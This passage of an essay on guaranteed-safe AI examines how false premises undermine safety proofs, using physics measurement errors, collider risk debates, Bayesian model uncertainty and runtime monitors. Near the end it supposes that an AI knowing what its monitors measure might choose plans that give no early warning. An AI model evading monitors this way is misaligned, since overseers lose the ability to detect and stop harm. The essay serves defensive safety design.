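Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into inadequate theories, inadequate models and mistakes in calculation. Machine-checked proofs remove most calculation mistakes, which is useful because such mistakes are common. In 1999, for example, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

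The remaining possible sources of error are the theory and the model. Carroll's argument makes a failure of basic theory unlikely at everyday energies, so most of the $10^{-3}$ has to allow for errors in the model. Failures of theory and of modelling are easy to confuse. Ord and colleagues class Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as a failure of theory, because nobody then knew about radioactivity, but his main mistake was in modelling how heat moves.

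One of their sources for the figure is the rate at which journals retract papers. In a large biomedical database, about 6 in 100,000 papers had been retracted. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers were scrutinized as much as those in the top journals. The true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also use hospital records, in which 1 to 2% of drug doses are wrong, to argue that a $10^{-3}$ chance of error per simple calculation is not unreasonable.

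These rates show that $10^{-3}$ is not absurdly pessimistic, but they measure errors such as misplaced decimal points in drug charts, which have little to do with whether a cooling law holds at 98 °C. Direct evidence for $10^{-3}$ at 95% confidence would require about 3,000 comparable safety arguments, all checked afterwards and none found flawed, and nobody has such a collection for powerful AI.

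When no probability has been calculated, people may make one up. Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere contains no probability, nor anything from which to derive one. Kent asked Hans Bethe, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had invented the figure and that it was far too large.

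### How often careful measurements disagree

Physical constants offer a better record, because scientists state an uncertainty and others later measure the same constant again. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined past measurements and recommended values, and found that the stated uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, $x_1\pm u_1$ and $x_2\pm u_2$, Bailey calculated

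$$z=\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2}}.$$

For example, $100\pm3$ and $125\pm4$ differ by 25, and their combined uncertainty is 5, so $z$ is 5. If errors followed a bell curve of the stated width, $z$ would exceed 5 about six times in ten million.

| Field | Quantities | $z$ above 5 | $z$ above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental constants | 7 | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Nuclear physics | 1,437 | 3.3% | 0.9% |
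| Particle physics | 864 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medicine | 310 | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 617 | 12% | 4.2% |
| Bell curve | – | 0.00006% | Practically never |

The last column matters for safety margins. Doubling a margin from 5 to 10 times the stated uncertainty makes a disagreement that exceeds it only about six times rarer in particle physics, and less than three times rarer for the fundamental constants.

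Some of these errors come from causes that nobody had thought of. During the Large Electron–Positron Collider's first five years, current leaking from a local electric railway flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbed its magnetic field, which affected measurements of the Z boson's mass.

Careful measurement does help. Large disagreements were much rarer when Bailey looked only at physical standards measured by six of the most experienced national laboratories. Much of the figure for the fundamental constants also comes from Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure.

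Errors in a model's basic structure seem to be more common. Hydrogeologists predict how water and pollution move underground using a conceptual model of which rocks are there and how water gets through them. Bredehoeft (2005, *The conceptualization model problem*) defines a surprise as new data that make the prevailing conceptual model invalid, and estimates that surprises occur in 20 to 30% of model analyses. Bredehoeft calls the data behind this estimate limited, and sees no ready remedy except to collect as much data as possible and stay willing to change the model.

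### Do these rates apply to a new technology?

The rates may be too low for a technology without precedent, because Bailey included only quantities that people had measured at least five times, usually with methods they had practised for years. But the rates could also be too high, because scientists choose error bars to describe typical errors, whereas someone proving a safety bound can choose pessimistic values on purpose, as the physicists did in 1946. A proof about an AI might also get far more scrutiny than an ordinary groundwater model.

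Asking which kind of premise is in doubt seems more useful than looking for one rate that covers them all. A $10^{-6}$ chance that energy conservation fails in a battery-powered robot would be a large overestimate. An untested closure for a hidden and complicated system looks more like the groundwater models. With the same $10^{-9}$ bound from the proof and the same $10^{-2}$ chance of harm if a premise is false, the total risk is about $10^{-8}$ when the chance of a false premise is $10^{-6}$, and $2\times10^{-3}$ when it is 20%. The totals differ by a factor of nearly 200,000, but in both cases most of the risk comes from the chance that a premise is false.

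### Colliders and the experiments nature had already run

Physicists have had to argue this way in public about whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Critics had three main fears. A collision might make a tiny black hole that swallowed the planet. It might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks, that converted ordinary matter into the same kind of matter. Or it might trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space falls into a lower-energy state and the change spreads outwards at the speed of light.

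Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started, CERN commissioned *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) to examine these fears. Much of its case rests on cosmic rays. A cosmic ray of $10^{17}$ electronvolts that hits a proton at rest makes as much energy available as an LHC collision, and more than $3\times10^{22}$ cosmic rays of at least that energy have hit the Earth. The LHC was expected to produce about $10^{17}$ collisions in each of its two largest detectors. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth, and about $10^{31}$ in the visible universe.

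The cosmic-ray argument doesn't require anyone to know which laws govern the collisions. Cosmic rays in effect supply data for conditions that no laboratory had reached. The survival of the Earth and the stars is evidence even about dangers that nobody has thought of, which a theoretical argument would not cover.

An earlier review, for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York, relied on cosmic rays less consistently. For vacuum decay, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, thought that theory alone could not give an unequivocal bound. They used an estimate that about $10^{47}$ comparable collisions had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC would add about $2\times10^{11}$, so they bounded the probability of disaster by

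$$\frac{2\times10^{11}}{10^{47}}=2\times10^{-36}.$$

For strangelets, however, Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theoretical reasons why dangerous ones should not exist or form. They said that the cosmic-ray evidence was not central.

### Why a cosmic ray is not quite a collider

The argument about strangelets applies a symmetry to only part of a system. By the principle of relativity, a cosmic-ray collision is the same as a collider's head-on collision seen by a fast-moving observer, so it makes the same particles. But this equivalence doesn't cover how fast those particles move relative to the Moon. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would hit the Moon's matter at enormous speed and might break up, whereas one made in a collider could be almost at rest.

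Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron on the Moon about $10^{28}$ times at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator, without destroying the Moon. This is reassuring about RHIC only if iron is a fair substitute for RHIC's gold and some strangelets would survive being slowed down. Arnon Dar's group avoided the second assumption by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some strangelets from those collisions would move slowly, end up inside new stars and make them explode. The group concluded from the observed rate of exploding stars that the risk from RHIC was below $2\times10^{-8}$.

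That bound has a gap too, because strangelets that decayed after, say, a millionth of a second would never reach a star but could still do harm in a laboratory. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* examined ways the bounds could fail. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that sufficiently unlikely assumptions make the bounds irrelevant, but they doubted those assumptions and replied that "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". As in the earlier result about data and extrapolation, even $10^{28}$ observations give no bound without some assumption that connects them to the new case.

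Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, found a better way to handle a doubtful premise. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate almost instantly, but nobody has observed this. So Giddings and Mangano assumed that the black holes don't evaporate, and examined what would follow.

The LHC could make black holes only if gravity became unusually strong below some distance. If that distance is under about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it is over about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed dense stars such as white dwarfs, but astronomers can see that these stars have survived for a billion years or more. The two ranges overlap, so every distance falls into at least one. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible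 growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars, and used conservation laws and well-tested physics to limit both.

### What the critics objected to

Kent objected first to how the physicists interpreted their numbers. Multiplying a risk of $2\times10^{-8}$ by a world population of 6 billion gives an expected 120 deaths, and Kent doubted that anyone would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The most cautious bound from the Moon's survival, $10^{-5}$, allows 60,000 expected deaths. Kent argued from British rules on radioactive waste that an acceptable risk of killing everyone should be far below $10^{-15}$ a year.

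These figures are upper bounds, and Kent stressed that the true risk could well be zero. But Dar's group had claimed that its bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. RHIC was due to run for ten years, so that is 50 million such runs, which at $2\times10^{-8}$ each add up to one expected catastrophe. After Kent's criticisms, the RHIC review withdrew its original suggestion that the cosmic-ray bounds were enough by themselves.

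More fundamentally, the bounds depend on assumptions about strangelets, and neither group said how confident it was in them. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument by Dar's group. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than 100,000 times the group's bound.

The argument about vacuum decay did turn out to have a serious flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people would find themselves on a surviving planet however common such disasters were, because nobody could observe the destruction of their own. Correcting for this with estimates of when planets formed, they put the risk from accelerators below $10^{-12}$ a year. Over ten years, that gives a limit of about $10^{-11}$, roughly $10^{24}$ times higher than the original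 figure of $2\times10^{-36}$. The evidence for safety was therefore far weaker than the original figure implied, although the danger itself had not changed.

Such tiny figures are still used. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$ at an Oxford conference. A probability that small can be correct within an argument, but no one can be that confident overall that nothing will go wrong.

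Combining several arguments can reduce the risk from a false premise, and Ord and colleagues praise the black-hole analysis for doing so. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that they all fail is 1 in a million. But Kent warns that the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments are not independent, because the cosmic-ray arguments also use theory. If all three arguments share an assumption that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is about 1 in 1,000.

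The reviewers were very probably right that the colliders were safe. The cosmic-ray evidence is strong wherever the natural collision closely resembles the artificial one, and the black-hole analysis is sound even if its most important theoretical premise is false. Designers of powerful AI can't use the same method for most of what worries them, because nothing like the plans such a system might make has already happened in nature.

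### Probabilities for unknown laws

A world model can try to represent the chance that a premise is false directly, by including several theories and giving each a probability. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that works this way. According to *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026), it forms hypotheses about the world, assigns them probabilities from prior beliefs and evidence, and uses them to judge how risky another AI's proposed action is. It never has to commit to a single theory, so it should be less prone to overconfidence.

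The difficulty is that evidence can't separate theories that agree about everything observed so far. Take two theories of the water-cooled machine part. Under theory $S$, the cooling coefficient stays at 0.83 kilowatts per degree, and the part settles at 98 °C when it runs at 50 kilowatts. Under theory $F$, the coefficient falls to 0.70 once the part is hotter than 60 °C, and the water boils. By Bayes' theorem,

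$$\frac{P(F\mid\text{data})}{P(S\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(F)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid F)}{P(\text{data}\mid S)}.$$

At 10 kilowatts the part only reaches 50 °C, so both theories predict the same readings and the last fraction is exactly 1. A million more tests at 10 kilowatts would not change the odds. The calculated risk of boiling stays at whatever probability the modeller initially gave theory $F$, whether that was 1% or one in a million.

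Worden emphasises that simpler theories deserve higher prior probabilities, and one common rule halves the probability for every extra bit needed to write a theory down. Theory $F$ has to specify a new coefficient and the temperature at which it starts to apply. If that takes 10 extra bits, theory $F$ starts out about 1,000 times less probable than theory $S$, and if it takes 20, about a million times less probable. But the number of bits depends on the language the modeller writes the theories in, and the shorter theory may not be the true one.

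The list of theories also has to include the true one. No physicist in 1910 could have given a probability to the modern theory of superconductivity. A modeller can reserve some probability for "something else", but then has to guess how much harm it would do. This is the $h$ that Ord and colleagues found hardest to estimate.

### Sets of possible laws

The alternative is to list the possible laws without assigning them probabilities and require safety under all of them. If theories $S$ and $F$ are both on the list, the verifier will reject 50 kilowatts, however unlikely theory $F$ seems. It will accept up to about 43 kilowatts, because at that power the part stays below 100 °C even with a coefficient of 0.70.

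This avoids arguing about odds, but there is no obvious place to end the list. If the coefficient could fall to 0.35, the limit drops to about 21 kilowatts. If it could fall to zero at any temperature above 50 °C, the verifier can't approve anything beyond the 10 kilowatts already tested. A list of every law consistent with the data allows any behavior outside the data, so it puts no bound on the error there.

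Getting a useful answer requires excluding some laws from the set, which in practice treats them as impossible. Choosing the set therefore has much the same effect as choosing a prior, but less visibly.

Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal to use a set of probability distributions falls between the two. A modeller might say that the probability of theory $F$ is between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$, and the verifier would then use $10^{-2}$. This is more honest than picking a single number, but someone still has to justify the upper limit.

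A sensible approach is to use sets where physics or measurement limits the range, such as when a laboratory has bounded a coefficient, and to state separately the probability that the truth lies outside the set. That probability should appear next to the guarantee, which is worth little without it.

### Listing the premises separately

A proof can help with this by naming every physical premise it uses. The chance $q$ that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of their individual chances, whether or not they are independent:

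$$q\le P(\text{premise 1 false})+P(\text{premise 2 false})+\cdots$$

Two proofs could show that the machine part's average temperature stays below 100 °C at 50 kilowatts. One relies on the cooling law, and the other on a switch that cuts the power when the part reaches 80 °C. The chances in the table are invented for illustration.

| Premise | Chance it is false | In the cooling-law proof? | In the switch proof? |
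|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden source of heat | $10^{-6}$ | Yes | Yes |
| Power never exceeds 50 kilowatts | $10^{-4}$ | Yes | Yes |
| Cooling law holds up to 98 °C | $10^{-1}$ | Yes | No |
| Switch works in time | $10^{-4}$ | No | Yes |
| Total | | About 10% | About 0.02% |

Both proofs may be valid, but the second is about 500 times less likely to rest on a false premise. The list also shows where more evidence would help. Testing the cooling law on a heated plate would strengthen the first proof greatly, while another check of energy conservation would hardly change it.

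### Checking the premises while the system runs

A runtime monitor can check some of the premises. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds called runtime monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. The decomposition suggests that it would still be useful, because a guarantee is conditional on its premises and a monitor can reduce the harm when one of them turns out to be false.

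Conservation laws suit this purpose because sensors can check whether the energy entering a system matches the energy leaving it plus the energy stored. Suppose a machine part receives 50 kilowatts of electrical power. The cooling water carries away 47 kilowatts, and the part is warming by 0.1 degrees per second, which takes another 5. That adds up to 52 kilowatts, 2 more than were supplied. If each of the three figures is accurate to within half a kilowatt, sensor error can explain at most 1.5 kilowatts of the excess. Some heat source missing from the premises must be supplying the rest, perhaps a reaction between the coating and the water, and the monitor should shut the part down.

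In general, each premise needs its own check. An energy balance, for example, will not reveal a bad closure, because any heat the water does not carry away warms the part and the total is still 50. To catch a bad closure, the monitor also has to divide the heat flow by the temperature difference and compare the result with the assumed coefficient.

The system also has to stop before the harm happens:

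$$\text{time to detect}+\text{time to stop}<\frac{\text{distance to harm}}{\text{fastest possible approach}}.$$

At 90 °C the part is 10 degrees from boiling, and conservation of energy limits its warming to one degree per second, so the monitor and the switch have a combined ten seconds to respond.

The way a system stops has to be safe as well. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a self-driving taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian. Its perception software misread the situation, and its planner began to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is normally a cautious response, but here it was based on the same mistaken picture of the world as the taxi's other actions.

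For many harms, there is also no balance to check. Worden argues that a world model for AI must cover people's minds and societies as well as the physical world, because unforeseen consequences affect all of them. Nobody knows of a conserved quantity that could be used to detect errors in a model of public opinion.

### Shorter horizons and limited reach

Designers can also shorten the period each proof covers. When the stability constant is positive, the effects of missing physics can grow exponentially over a long forecast. Measuring the state at short intervals and starting a new proof each time limits that growth.

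A cautious start can test a premise while exposure is still low. The argument by Ellis and colleagues against strangelet production at the LHC depended on a model in which collisions between heavy nuclei behave like a very hot furnace, where a strangelet is as hard to make as an ice cube. They planned to test the model on the first thousand such collisions. RHIC's planned total was about $2\times10^{11}$, and they expected a comparable number at the LHC, so the test would use about one part in 200 million of the exposure.

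Short horizons can miss harms that arrive late. A proof that nobody will fall ill in the next hour doesn't rule out the release of a pathogen in the fifty-ninth minute. The specification must therefore also forbid any state from which later harm can't be prevented.

Limiting what the system can reach instead reduces the harm that follows if a premise is false. A chemical plant that holds ten grams of its ingredients instead of ten tonnes can release at most a millionth as much chemical energy, whether or not the reactions were listed. Removing a robot's wheels or a laboratory's supply of certain chemicals has a similar effect. If such limits cut the chance of harm given a false premise from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$, the total in the opening example falls from $10^{-5}$ to about $10^{-7}$. To get the same reduction by improving the premises, we would have to make them about a hundred times less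 likely to be false.

These limits also make the system less useful, and each has to suit the harm it is meant to prevent. A small battery doesn't stop an AI from sending a dangerous message, so to prevent that harm, designers have to restrict which messages it can send.

### When the first violation is already irreversible

A monitor acts only after something has gone wrong. If a cooling law begins to fail at 85 °C, the monitor has time to detect it, but a bomb with an unexpected source of energy would explode before anyone could read the instruments. Vacuum decay is the extreme case. It would spread at the speed of light, so no warning could arrive before it.

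For harms like these, monitoring can reduce the chance of the first disaster only if the false premise first leads to a harmless error that the monitor can detect, as would have happened if the furnace model had failed in the LHC's early collisions. An AI that knows what its monitors measure might also choose plans that give no early sign. Without an early sign, protection has to come from evidence gathered beforehand, limits on what the system can reach, or a decision not to run it.
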